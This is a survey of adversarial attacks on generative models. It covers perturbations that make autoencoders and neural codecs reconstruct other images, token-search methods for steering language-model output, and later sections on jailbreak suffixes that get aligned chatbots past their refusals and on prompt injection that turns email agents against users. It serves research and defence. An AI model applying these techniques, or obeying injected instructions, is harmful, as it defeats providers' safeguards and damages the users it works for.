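# Adversarial attacks on generative models: threat models for editing, forgery and extraction

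## Generative models, attacks on them, and how a threat model is stated

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new images, text or sound resembling the examples in its training data. Research on attacking generative models grew out of earlier work on classifiers, which take an input and return a label from a fixed list ("panda", "stop sign", "spam"). Researchers were already studying how to evade spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed how an optimiser can find small changes to an input that change the label a model returns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the field published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this history. Attacks on generators followed within a few years, beginning with autoencoders. What an attacker can do to a generator depends a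 good deal on how it is built, so this section describes the designs first.

### Four kinds of generator

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of two neural networks. An encoder compresses an input x, say a photograph, into a latent code z, a list of numbers far shorter than the list of pixel values, and a decoder rebuilds a picture from that code. Strictly, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each entry of the code, and the model then draws the code as z = μ + σr, where r is standard Gaussian noise. Training minimises a sum of two terms, given here much as in Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*:

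−E(log P(x|z)) + KL(Q(z|x) ‖ P(z))

The first term is large when the decoder rebuilds x badly. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes, Q, differs from a fixed distribution P, generally a standard Gaussian. This second term keeps the space of codes free of gaps, so that a user can draw a random code, run the decoder alone and get a plausible new picture. Similar codes should also give similar pictures, so anyone who can change the code can use it to edit the picture.

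The generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator, which turns a random latent code into a sample, and a discriminator, which takes a sample and outputs the probability that it is real. Training pushes one quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E(log D(x)) + E(log(1 − D(G(z))))

Here x is a real sample and G(z) a generated one. The training program alternates between updating the discriminator to raise this quantity and updating the generator to lower it, holding the other network fixed each time, and stops when neither improves. The developer can then discard the discriminator. Publishing it is risky because its score can be extremely high on pictures it saw in training, and Sun and colleagues list an attack that uses this for membership inference (deciding whether a given item was in a model's training data). A plain GAN has no encoder, so someone who wants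 the code behind an existing picture has to search for it.

A diffusion model generates by removing noise. In training, the program takes a picture x₀ and mixes in a known amount of Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t grows, so xₜ is almost pure noise at late steps. The network receives xₜ, the step and usually a caption, and training minimises the squared error of its estimate of n. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it. Many image generators work on latent codes, which an autoencoder's encoder produces by compressing pictures and its decoder turns back into pixels. Attacks can target the encoder because a common way to edit a photograph is to encode it, add some noise to the code and remove that noise under a new instruction, so a corrupted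 code spoils the edit. With a deterministic sampling procedure, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the picture, and running the steps backwards from a picture gives an estimate of its starting noise. A provider can therefore hide a mark in the starting noise and look for it later.

A language model of the usual kind writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It factors the probability of a text into a product:

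P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂|w₁) · … · P(wₙ|w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it and runs the network again. Training first raises the probability of the actual next token across a very large body of text. Further training on human-written answers and human preferences then makes the model follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Attackers manipulate the model through its prompt. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of these systems' weaknesses to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved web page can work as a command. The same token-by-token method generates images and sound, once an encoder has converted them into tokens.

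### Adversarial perturbations, from labels to pictures

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a model behave very differently. The definition is easiest to pin down for a classifier f, because there the behaviour is a single label. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, state the problem as follows:

minimise L(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

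L is a distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. In a targeted attack the constraint becomes f(x′) = yₜ, where yₜ is a label of the attacker's choice. Much of the literature turns the problem round and fixes the distance in advance. Write the perturbation as δ = x′ − x, the correct label as y and the model's training loss as ℓ. The task is then:

maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

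The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. It limits the change to each pixel under the ℓ∞ norm, the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images under the ℓ2 norm, and the number of pixels changed under the ℓ0 norm.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to attack this problem when the model's weights are to hand. Vassilev and colleagues credit it to work that Madry and others published in 2018. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs like this:

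1. Set δ to zero, or to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. Training computes gradients with respect to the weights; here the weights stay fixed and the pixels move.
3. Shift every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(g).
4. Project back into the allowed region, by clipping each entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε and each pixel of x + δ to lie in its valid range.
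5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds or until the label flips.

The method is called descent, even though it raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. A targeted attack reverses the sign in step 3 and computes the loss for the target label. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. Four upward steps bring it to 128. A fifth would bring it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. A change of 8 levels is hard to see, but the effects on the loss add up across the image. Moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss raises it by approximately ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

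With a generator, the constraint f(x′) ≠ f(x) loses its meaning. Two runs of an image model on the same prompt give different pictures and neither is an error. Kos and colleagues, who were attacking autoencoders, kept the form of the problem and changed the judge:

minimise L(x, x′) subject to ORACLE(G(x′)) = yₜ

G(x′) is the generator's output and the oracle is anything that reliably recognises the kind of output the attacker wants. That may be a classifier the attacker trains, or a person looking at the results. A person has no gradient, so in practice the optimiser works on a stand-in, some distance D between the output and a target:

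minimise D(G(x + δ), target) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

PGD applies to this unchanged, but the result now depends heavily on the choice of D, because an attack can reduce D without producing anything a viewer would call a success. For images, D may compare pixels or latent codes. Comparing latent codes takes less computation because the decoder need not run. Sound is also a continuous signal, so the method carries over, though "small" now has to mean hard to hear, and the quantity of interest may be how closely a synthetic voice matches a speaker. Text is harder to attack this way because tokens are discrete, so the gradient can suggest a replacement but cannot be followed in small steps. A changed word is also visible to any reader.

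Because generation is random, a perturbation computed for one draw of noise may fail on the next, so a careful attacker minimises the average of D over many draws. Averaging over rotations, crops or changes of lighting in the same way, called expectation over transformation, helps a perturbation keep working after such changes. Success is then measured as a rate over repeated runs.

The budget need not concern pixels either. Sun and colleagues describe an attack by Pasquini and others on a GAN whose operator tests whether each incoming latent code looks like a genuine random draw. The attacker minimises the distance between the output and a target picture plus a penalty:

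Σᵢ wᵢ · (mᵢ(z₀) − mᵢ(z))²

Here mᵢ(z₀) is the i-th statistical moment (mean, variance and so on) of a code drawn honestly, mᵢ(z) is the same moment of the doctored code, and wᵢ is a weight. The budget keeps these moments close because the operator's test checks them, and the doctored code is meant to pass that test.

### What a threat model has to state

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, the defender's means, the order in which they act, and what counts as success. Results that look contradictory often rest on different threat models, and Vassilev and colleagues complain that papers in the field are "routinely incomparable" for this reason.

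In generative AI, the party that computes a perturbation can be different from the party being guarded against. An illustrator who adds a protective perturbation to a drawing before posting it, to spoil a model's use of it, runs the same kind of optimisation as someone trying to fool a face-recognition system. From here on, "attacker" means the party the threat model guards against and "defender" means the party it protects, whichever of them runs the optimiser. Here, the illustrator is the defender and the would-be imitator is the attacker. Some authors assign the roles differently. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, count open-source tools that let artists poison training data as a growing risk to image models, while acknowledging that the tools exist to protect copyright.

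A threat model also specifies what each party can see. In the white-box setting, the party computing the attack has the model's weights and can run PGD directly. Few real attackers on a commercial service have this access, but the setting is worth studying because it tests a system against the worst case. In the black-box setting, the party can only send queries. It can still estimate a gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change or, if the service returns only labels, by following the boundary where the label changes. For classifiers, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Some services that generate text return token probabilities, while others return only the words. In the no-box setting, the party cannot query the model and has only some of its outputs, such as a provider's images collected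 from the web.

These terms have different meanings in different papers. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more strictly, as full knowledge that includes the training data, and put a range of "gray-box" cases between white-box and black-box. Sun and colleagues call an attacker black-box if the attacker has only generated data, whether obtained by querying the model or from an unwitting user. They call an attacker who also controls the latent code "partial black-box". Their definition of black-box merges the black-box and no-box settings.

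Someone without access to the target model can compute the attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works against the target. Researchers only partly understand why attacks transfer. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Demontis and others, which found that the two main factors are the target's inherent vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. The illustrator has to rely on transfer because she cannot know which model an imitator will use, and it may not exist yet when she posts the drawing.

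It also matters who acts last. Once a protected picture is online, its perturbation is fixed, and the attacker can take as long as he likes to remove it. He can use purification, which processes an input to remove an adversarial perturbation while keeping the content. Compressing and decompressing the file may be enough, or adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. Kos and colleagues note that even a plain autoencoder removes some kinds of noise, because its latent code is too small to encode them. A company that runs a model behind an interface is better placed, since it can respond to a new attack by changing the model or the filter around it.

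The party that moves last can also adapt. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In work on classifiers, Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to get past ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and Tramèr and others used them to circumvent thirteen published defences. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that whoever proposes a defence should also try hard to break it. A protection rate measured only against attackers who do not know about the protection is an upper bound on the rate against adaptive attackers, and probably a loose one.

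A threat model should also justify the limits it places on the attacker. The requirement that a perturbation be invisible to humans comes from research on classifiers. It suits the illustrator, who does not want to ruin her drawing, but many attackers do not need it. In a study summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and others examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used an optimiser. For attacks that alter no input, the budget is measured in queries, money or computing time.

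Finally, a threat model states how success is measured. Kos and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs a single good result can produce many candidates and pick the best by eye, whereas one who needs many results must have an automatic test. The best case is the right measure for the first attacker, and the average is right for the second. The choice of statistic also matters in membership inference. Sun and colleagues describe a test in which a developer trains a model on half of a dataset and checks whether an attack can tell the two halves apart; any success rate above 0.5 beats guessing. But the same overall rate can come from an attack that is slightly better than chance on everyone or from one that is nearly certain about a few people. These are different threats, so researchers also report how many members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

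### Editing, forgery and extraction

The nine cases that follow fall roughly into three groups by the aim of the attack. Editing alters someone's picture, whether a stranger has a model rewrite a photograph or a doctored input makes an autoencoder return a different image. Forgery makes something pass as the work of a person or system that did not make it, such as a painting in a living artist's style, a cloned voice, or a picture carrying the hidden watermark of a provider that never generated it. Extraction recovers training data or the model itself, the latter often by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Text that steers a language model fits these groups least well, since its usual purpose is to get around a provider's restrictions. This report uses its own grouping, and two published taxonomies divide the field differently.

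Sun and colleagues sort attacks by which of five components they target: the training data, the latent code, the generator or decoder, the discriminator or encoder, and the generated data. Poisoning alters the training data, while evasion uses an altered picture to fool the encoder or an altered latent code to fool the generator. Membership inference, attribute inference (guessing a sensitive attribute of a record) and model extraction all use the generator's output. The scheme makes gaps in the research easy to see. In 2021 Sun and colleagues could cite only sixteen papers in all, including seven on evasion and one on model extraction, and they marked several combinations as unexplored, such as membership inference through a VAE's encoder. However, the scheme covers only GANs and VAEs, and it doesn't distinguish between roles. A thief who alters a picture to fool an encoder and a photographer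 who does so to protect a portrait fall in the same cell of the table. A forged watermark doesn't fit naturally in any cell, because it deceives a detector outside the model.

NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, is broader and starts from the system's security. It classifies attacks by five criteria: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. For generative systems it recognises four goals: disrupting the service for others (availability), making the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants (integrity), obtaining restricted information (privacy), and getting round limits the owner has placed on its use (misuse). The stage of the life cycle matters because someone can tamper with a model before its user receives it. For example, a backdoored generative network behaves normally until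 a chosen trigger appears in its input.

Extraction fits clearly under privacy in this scheme, where Vassilev and colleagues put attacks on both training data and model weights. Forgery has no clear place. They treat watermarks as a mitigation and warn that no technique is robust under all circumstances and that many powerful attacks exist. Editing fits even less well. When a stranger feeds someone's holiday photograph to an image editor that has no rule against it, the service stays available, the model works as its owner intended, no secret leaks and no restriction is bypassed. The harm falls on the person in the photograph, who neither owns nor uses the system.

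## Images that an autoencoder reconstructs as something else

Two groups developed the first attacks on generative models at about the same time. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, and Kos and colleagues both looked for images that a person sees as one thing and an autoencoder reconstructs as another. It was much less clear who would want to fool an autoencoder than who would want to fool a spam filter, so Kos and colleagues had to construct a situation in which the attack would hurt someone.

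In one attack scenario, a sender and a receiver share a VAE to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the latent code, from which the receiver's decoder rebuilds the picture. The attacker cannot alter the transmitted data but has a copy of the VAE and can put a picture in front of the sender, for example on a web page. The sender might see and encode a picture of a kitten, which the decoder rebuilds as a request to pay money into the attacker's account. Decoding may also happen later, as when a surveillance system compresses its video for another program to analyse afterwards.

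This threat model assumes the attacker has white-box access and a few examples of what he wants the receiver to see. His image must pass for an ordinary one. The defender does nothing to stop the attack, which limits what we can conclude from the results.

### Three attacks and their losses

Kos and colleagues wrote all three attacks as one problem with an interchangeable loss ℒ:

minimise λ · ‖x′ − x‖ + ℒ(x′)

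The weight λ sets the penalty for changing the picture, in place of a fixed perturbation budget, and the attacker tries several values of λ. Below, enc and dec are the encoder and decoder, xₜ is a target picture and yₜ is its class.

The classifier attack turns the problem back into one that researchers already knew how to solve. The attacker freezes the VAE, trains a small classifier on its latent codes, and then looks for a picture whose code the classifier assigns to the target class:

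ℒ = −log P(yₜ | enc(x′))

The output attack compares finished pictures. It reuses the VAE's training loss, but measures the reconstruction error against the target's reconstruction instead of the input:

ℒ = H(dec(enc(xₜ)), dec(enc(x′))) + KL(Q(z|x′) ‖ P(z))

H is the cross-entropy, which here adds up the mismatch pixel by pixel. This is the slowest of the three because the decoder runs at every step.

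The latent attack ignores the output and matches the codes:

ℒ = ‖enc(xₜ) − enc(x′)‖₂

If two pictures have the same code, the decoder reconstructs them identically. The attacker can also target the average code of many pictures, which makes it possible to choose a digit's slant or line thickness, for example, without having a picture that shows it. An untargeted version, which pushed the code as far as possible from its starting point, usually failed because the distance can grow indefinitely without producing a reasonable picture.

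Tabacof and colleagues also arrived at the latent attack, but they compared the full distributions that a VAE's encoder outputs for the adversarial image x′ and the target xₜ, using KL(Q(z|x′) ‖ Q(z|xₜ)). When both images give the same standard deviations σᵢ, this reduces to Σᵢ (μ′ᵢ − μₜᵢ)² / 2σᵢ², which gives the most weight to differences in the latent dimensions where σᵢ is smallest.

### Why a faint change can move the code

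A toy encoder shows where the attack gets its leverage. Suppose the code is a single number, the weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.02, about 5 levels out of 255, moves the code by 0.0002. Now change every pixel by 0.02, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the contributions have the same sign, and the code moves by

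10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

For codes close to a standard Gaussian, a shift of 2 is two standard deviations, enough to move a value from fairly high to fairly low. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the code by only 0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundred times less, because its contributions mostly cancel. Kos and colleagues tested this on a real VAE and found that random noise as strong as an adversarial perturbation left the reconstructions essentially unchanged.

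The toy example also shows a limit on the attacker, because halving the pixel change halves the distance the code moves. A real code also has many entries (Kos and colleagues used 50 for handwritten digits and 2,048 for faces), so one set of pixel changes has to move all of them to the right values at once.

### Tests on digits, house numbers and faces

Kos and colleagues tested the attacks mainly on a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an added discriminator to make its images sharper. They used three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (celebrity faces, at 64 by 64 pixels).

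To score thousands of digits automatically, the researchers ran each doctored picture through the autoencoder, fed the reconstruction back into the encoder and classified the resulting code. They counted how often the reconstruction was no longer classified as the original digit, and how often it was classified as the target digit. The second encoding matters because the classifier is itself easy to fool. When the classifier attack targeted the digit 4 on MNIST, the classifier labelled every doctored picture a 4. After the second encoding, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5.

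The latent attack did far better on MNIST, though a bad choice of target could make it fail. When the target was a picture of a 0, the attack succeeded for every test image of every other digit. When the target was one randomly chosen 8, it never produced an 8, although nearly all the outputs no longer looked like the original digit. When the target was the average code of all the training 8s, between 12% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the starting digit.

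The output attack also worked on MNIST, but its exact rates are doubtful. In the appendix, the tables for the output attack and the latent attack match to the second decimal for all 90 pairs of digits. According to the text, the two attacks used the same target images, but two different losses would still be very unlikely to agree that closely. A copying error seems more likely.

On SVHN, some methods worked much better than others. Kos and colleagues found no value of λ that made the classifier attack work. Of 100 pictures with 0 as the target, the latent attack made the autoencoder reconstruct about 85 as convincing zeros, and the output attack about 5. The next table gives the average size of the changes and the computing time.

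| Attack | Mean ℓ2 change, MNIST | Mean ℓ2 change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 pictures (MNIST, SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277, 274 |
| Output | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734, 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236, 242 |

On SVHN, the latent attack distorted the images more than the other attacks did, which may explain some of its lead. In a sample of twelve altered inputs, two already looked like zeros and two more were ambiguous. The changes were sizeable on MNIST too, with a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.105. That is about 27 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the cross-entropy loss implies.

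Kos and colleagues judged the attacks on CelebA by eye because faces have no natural classes. The output attack came closer to the target than the latent attack did, and it changed the input less (8.98 against 9.78). They nonetheless write in their summary that the latent attack consistently gave the best results. The CelebA results make that claim too strong, although the latent attack was the fastest method and clearly the best on SVHN.

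### Does attacking the output work?

Tabacof and colleagues first tried attacking the output, but gave up because this only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues replied that the failed attack sounded like their own output attack, which they had found very successful. However, their output attack also mostly failed on SVHN, which both groups used. The two groups' results conflict only on MNIST, and Tabacof and colleagues had not tried faces.

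*Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018), a follow-up involving two of the three original authors, tested both attacks on 20 pairs of pictures per dataset, with 51 settings of the trade-off between distorting the input and reaching the target. The score for each pair is the area under the curve that plots the distortion of the input against the remaining distance from output to target. A score near 100 means the attack made almost no progress toward the target. DRAW, in the last row, is an autoencoder that builds up its picture in steps and attends to one region at a time.

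| Model | MNIST: latent, output | SVHN: latent, output | CelebA: latent, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 27, 35 | 19, 19 | 31, 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35, 56 | 18, 19 | 28, 24 |
| DRAW (16 steps) | 91, 69 | 96, 34 | 97, 40 |

Attacking the output does work, and for faces it works slightly better, as Kos and colleagues had found. Neither group determined why the first attempt produced only blur. The DRAW results show that testing with only one attack can overstate robustness. The model looks almost immune to the latent attack, but the output attack removes most of that apparent robustness on SVHN and CelebA.

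Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also objected that Kos and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a classifier assigned the output to the target's class. Matching the class is easier than reproducing the target picture, and the classifier needs labelled data. By the stricter standard Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used, no attack made an autoencoder reproduce the target well without visibly distorting the input.

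That fits what Tabacof and colleagues found in 2016, when they tested 25 pairs of pictures at 100 settings each. Moving the output closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion, until the codes matched and the curve flattened. They had hoped for a sudden drop, as with classifiers, where a tiny change flips the label. But they found the same straight-line relationship in a classifier's raw scores, before the last layer converts them into probabilities. That conversion turns a modest change in score into a large change in probability. An autoencoder has no such last step to help the attacker, so it was much harder to attack than a classifier. The toy encoder above behaves the same way.

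### Who would hold the weights, and who would be harmed

The scenario was weak in 2017 for several reasons. Two people who share a private VAE have no reason to give an attacker a copy. The sender also has the decoder, so she could reconstruct her picture before sending it and see that the kitten is missing. Almost nobody sent pictures this way, either. Kos and colleagues could only cite published proposals for compression with neural networks, and they did not attack any of them.

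A compression format is useful only if everyone can decode it, so Chen and Ma (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Image Compression*, assumed that an attacker would have the published model, including its weights. That assumption became more realistic in September 2025, when ISO published *JPEG AI learning-based image coding system*. JPEG, the committee behind it, describes it as the first international standard for image coding learned end to end. The committee lists cloud storage and visual surveillance among its intended uses and has shown a phone decoding 4K images, but this is still some way short of wide use.

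Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) came closest to the original scenario on such systems in *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*. They matched latent codes so closely that two different pictures compressed to the same file. Ordinary gradient descent either stalled or turned the first picture into the second, so they let the optimiser change only a regular grid of pixels. On two simple neural codecs, the attack succeeded every time at the three lowest quality settings. On a more elaborate one, it succeeded in at most 33% of attempts, and it never worked at settings of 5 and above or on ordinary JPEG. However, neural codecs produce smaller files than JPEG only at settings below 5, where the attack can succeed.

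This attack threatens anyone who relies on a digital signature computed from the compressed file, because an attacker can swap the picture and keep the signature valid. The altered pictures are visibly noisy, with an average structural similarity to the originals of 0.71 to 0.75, where 1 means identical.

Madden and colleagues stopped all collisions in their tests by running part of the codec at half numerical precision. They tried this only against their existing attack, so an adaptive attacker might do better. The defence may also do little for people who look at the decoded picture. Madden and colleagues had noticed the effect when a reduced-precision mode on their graphics cards prevented collisions, even though the codes still came just as close. Differences that small are enough to stop one image's signature from being valid for another, but a viewer would probably still see the wrong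 image.

Other attackers may only want to cause damage. *MALICE* (2022) tested 36 versions of six compression models and reports that faint changes to a picture made its compressed file up to 56 times larger with white-box access, but less than twice as large with black-box access. This harms whoever pays for storage or bandwidth. Chen and Ma instead maximised the distortion of the decoded picture and found that every type of codec they examined was vulnerable at full image resolution. Even without an attacker, compressing a picture 50 times in a row with a neural codec damaged it.

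Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, extended such tests to versions of the new JPEG AI standard and nine other codecs, using six white-box attacks. The choice of loss mattered here too. With some losses, the codec reproduced the attacked pictures more faithfully than the clean ones.

### Hardening the autoencoder, and what remained of the attack

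Researchers also tried to build autoencoders that resist attack. Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, found that training a VAE to keep separate features in separate entries of its code made it harder to attack but worsened its reconstructions. Applying the same training to a VAE with several layers of codes recovered much of the quality. Other models remained vulnerable, and *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows that small changes to one reference picture can move its encoding to very different regions of the code space. For compression, Chen and Ma recommended adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training set, and a method that encodes flipped and rotated copies of a picture and keeps the one that is reconstructed best.

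Other work assumes the attacker can alter the code itself, which Kos and colleagues had ruled out. Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, changed codes so that the decoded picture switched class while a classifier remained about as confident as before. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) applies small changes to codes to spoil the decoder's output, in one case aiming for an all-black image. An attacker with this access could also replace the code outright, so limiting the size of the change makes sense only if someone inspects the codes before they are decoded.

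By 2021 the latent attack had become the standard test. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) ranks it as the best-performing attack on VAEs, citing Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues among others, although Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues' average scores favour the output attack (33 against 46 for the latent attack, where lower means easier to attack). The latent attack is practical because it needs no labels or decoder, can use any picture as the target, and also affects whatever system uses the code next. Many later image generators begin by encoding a picture in this way, so people now use the same loss to try to protect their photographs from AI editing.

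## Text that steers a language model's output

The attacks on autoencoders relied on the combined effect of thousands of tiny changes to pixels. An optimiser cannot change a word by a tiny amount, so researchers needed other methods for text. They also had to decide what to aim for, because a language model can answer a prompt in an almost unlimited number of ways, and many of those answers may suit the attacker equally well.

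### Searching over tokens

Suppose an attacker can add tokens a to a prompt x and wants the model to output a text y. Since the log-probability of y is a sum over its tokens, the attacker's problem is:

maximise over a: log P(y | x, a) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, a, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The loss is the same quantity with its sign reversed. With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible choices of a. Changing one token at a time reduces this to 640,000 possible swaps at each step, but the attacker has to run the model to find out how a swap actually changes the loss.

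With white-box access, the gradient narrows the choice. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. If e is the embedding of the current token, g the gradient of the loss at e, and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, then the predicted change in the loss is:

(e′ − e) · g

This takes far less computing than running the model, so the attacker can calculate it for the whole vocabulary. But the prediction is accurate only close to e, and other tokens are rarely that close. For example, if an embedding has a single entry and the loss is 1 − 2e + 4e², the gradient at the current token, e = 0, is −2. For two candidate tokens at 0.2 and 1.5, the gradient predicts that the loss will fall by 0.4 and 3, respectively. The loss actually falls by 0.24 for the first and rises by 6 for the second.

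The search therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on swaps from the shortlist, keeps the one with the lowest measured loss, and repeats the process from the new text.

### From summaries to chatbots

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked translation and summarisation models. When they optimised the embeddings freely and then picked the nearest real words, all 100 attempts to plant chosen words in a summary failed. They instead moved the solution back to real words at every step and added a penalty, Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖₂, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th word's embedding. This penalty leaves most words unchanged, so the perturbation budget is, in effect, a number of words. Squaring the lengths would spread small changes over the whole sentence and replace nearly every word.

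One version of the attack tried to change the output at every position. It succeeded for 84% to 86% of summaries by changing two or three input words on average, but the criterion was lenient, since a summary that kept all its words but shifted them by one place could also count. Another version tried to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. In English-to-German translation, it succeeded every time with one keyword and in 69.6% of attempts with three. But to produce three keywords, it had to change an average of 5.3 words in sentences that averaged only 11.5 words.

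A reader would notice many of these changes. The optimiser put near-synonyms of "police" and "arrest" into a report on food shortages to get "police arrest" into its summary. Cheng and colleagues argued that their changes preserved meaning, because an automatic tool detected a different sentiment in only 2.2% of the altered sentences, but a sentence's subject can change without affecting its sentiment. They concluded that these models were more robust than image classifiers, partly because people can see a changed word.

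Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence that would work in front of any input, and no longer tried to preserve the original sentence. They did this by minimising the average loss over many inputs. Once someone with white-box access has computed such a trigger, anyone can use it.

Wallace and colleagues tested their triggers on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. No single sentence would naturally continue every input, so they chose triggers that made a set of racist statements more likely, and found that thirty statements were enough. With a six-token trigger, 63 of 100 samples contained explicit racism, compared with 2 of 100 when the prompt was only the most suggestive word in the trigger. They computed the trigger on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, but it also worked in 58%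 of samples from a version with 345 million.

By 2023, developers were training chat models to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a suffix that a user could add to such a request to get an answer. Many different answers would do, so their target y was only a short opening that agrees to the request. They expected the model to continue from there.

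An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chose one position in advance at each step and tested swaps only there, whereas Zou and colleagues tested swaps across the whole suffix. When the goal was to make a model output an exact harmful string, the wider search succeeded for 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, two small open models, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. A suffix optimised on 25 harmful requests also worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama 2. The search was slow, running 500 steps with 512 tests each, or 256,000 tests for one suffix of 20 tokens.

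### How far the suffixes transferred

Zou and colleagues drew most attention for their results on commercial models whose weights they did not have. They computed suffixes on open models and tried them on the commercial ones with 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0% to PaLM-2, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Counting a success when any suffix worked is reasonable for a user who can keep trying, but it overstates how well each suffix worked. No single suffix worked for more than 34.5% of requests to GPT-4, which complied with 8.0% without any suffix. For PaLM-2, the researchers also counted a success if any of eight answers complied. An answer counted as complying if it was a reasonable attempt, even if it was incorrect.

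Adversarial suffixes transfer between models less widely than the title of Zou and colleagues' paper suggests. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4 and none to Llama 2 or Gemma. Suffixes computed on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did not work even on the 13-billion-parameter version. Zou and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3.5 might be a special case because they computed their suffixes on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

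In tests on a Qwen model, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that choosing the candidate swaps at random worked about as well as choosing them by gradient, and sometimes better. The search still measured the loss for each candidate, and that step may have accounted for most of the method's success all along. If so, keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than it would if attacks needed gradients, although the attacker still needs some kind of score from the model.

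### When the user is the attacker

The suffixes looked like gibberish, but that did not matter for jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around the provider's restrictions. The user types the suffix, so there is no person to hide it from and no need to limit visible changes. The user is still constrained by the length of the prompt, the cost of queries, any automatic filter, and the risk that the provider closes the account.

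The user can also change the original request. One author of the 2023 suffix paper spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that the suffixes had failed to get past GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them through. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks on language models. In work on images, by contrast, a standard algorithm such as PGD could usually do better than any person.

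The defenders are the provider and anyone the answer could help to harm. When users prompt a model to extract memorised text, the defender may be an author. A provider can keep changing the filters on a model it runs itself, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot change the filters on downloaded copies.

### When someone else writes the text

In prompt injection, a third party attacks a user by putting instructions into something the model will read while working for that user. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF with hidden instructions that make an email assistant delete the user's messages. Wallace and colleagues had earlier described an attacker who alters a web page so that a question-answering system gives a vulgar or malicious answer. Such attacks can now do more harm because many language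 models run as agents, which can send messages, edit files and use other software.

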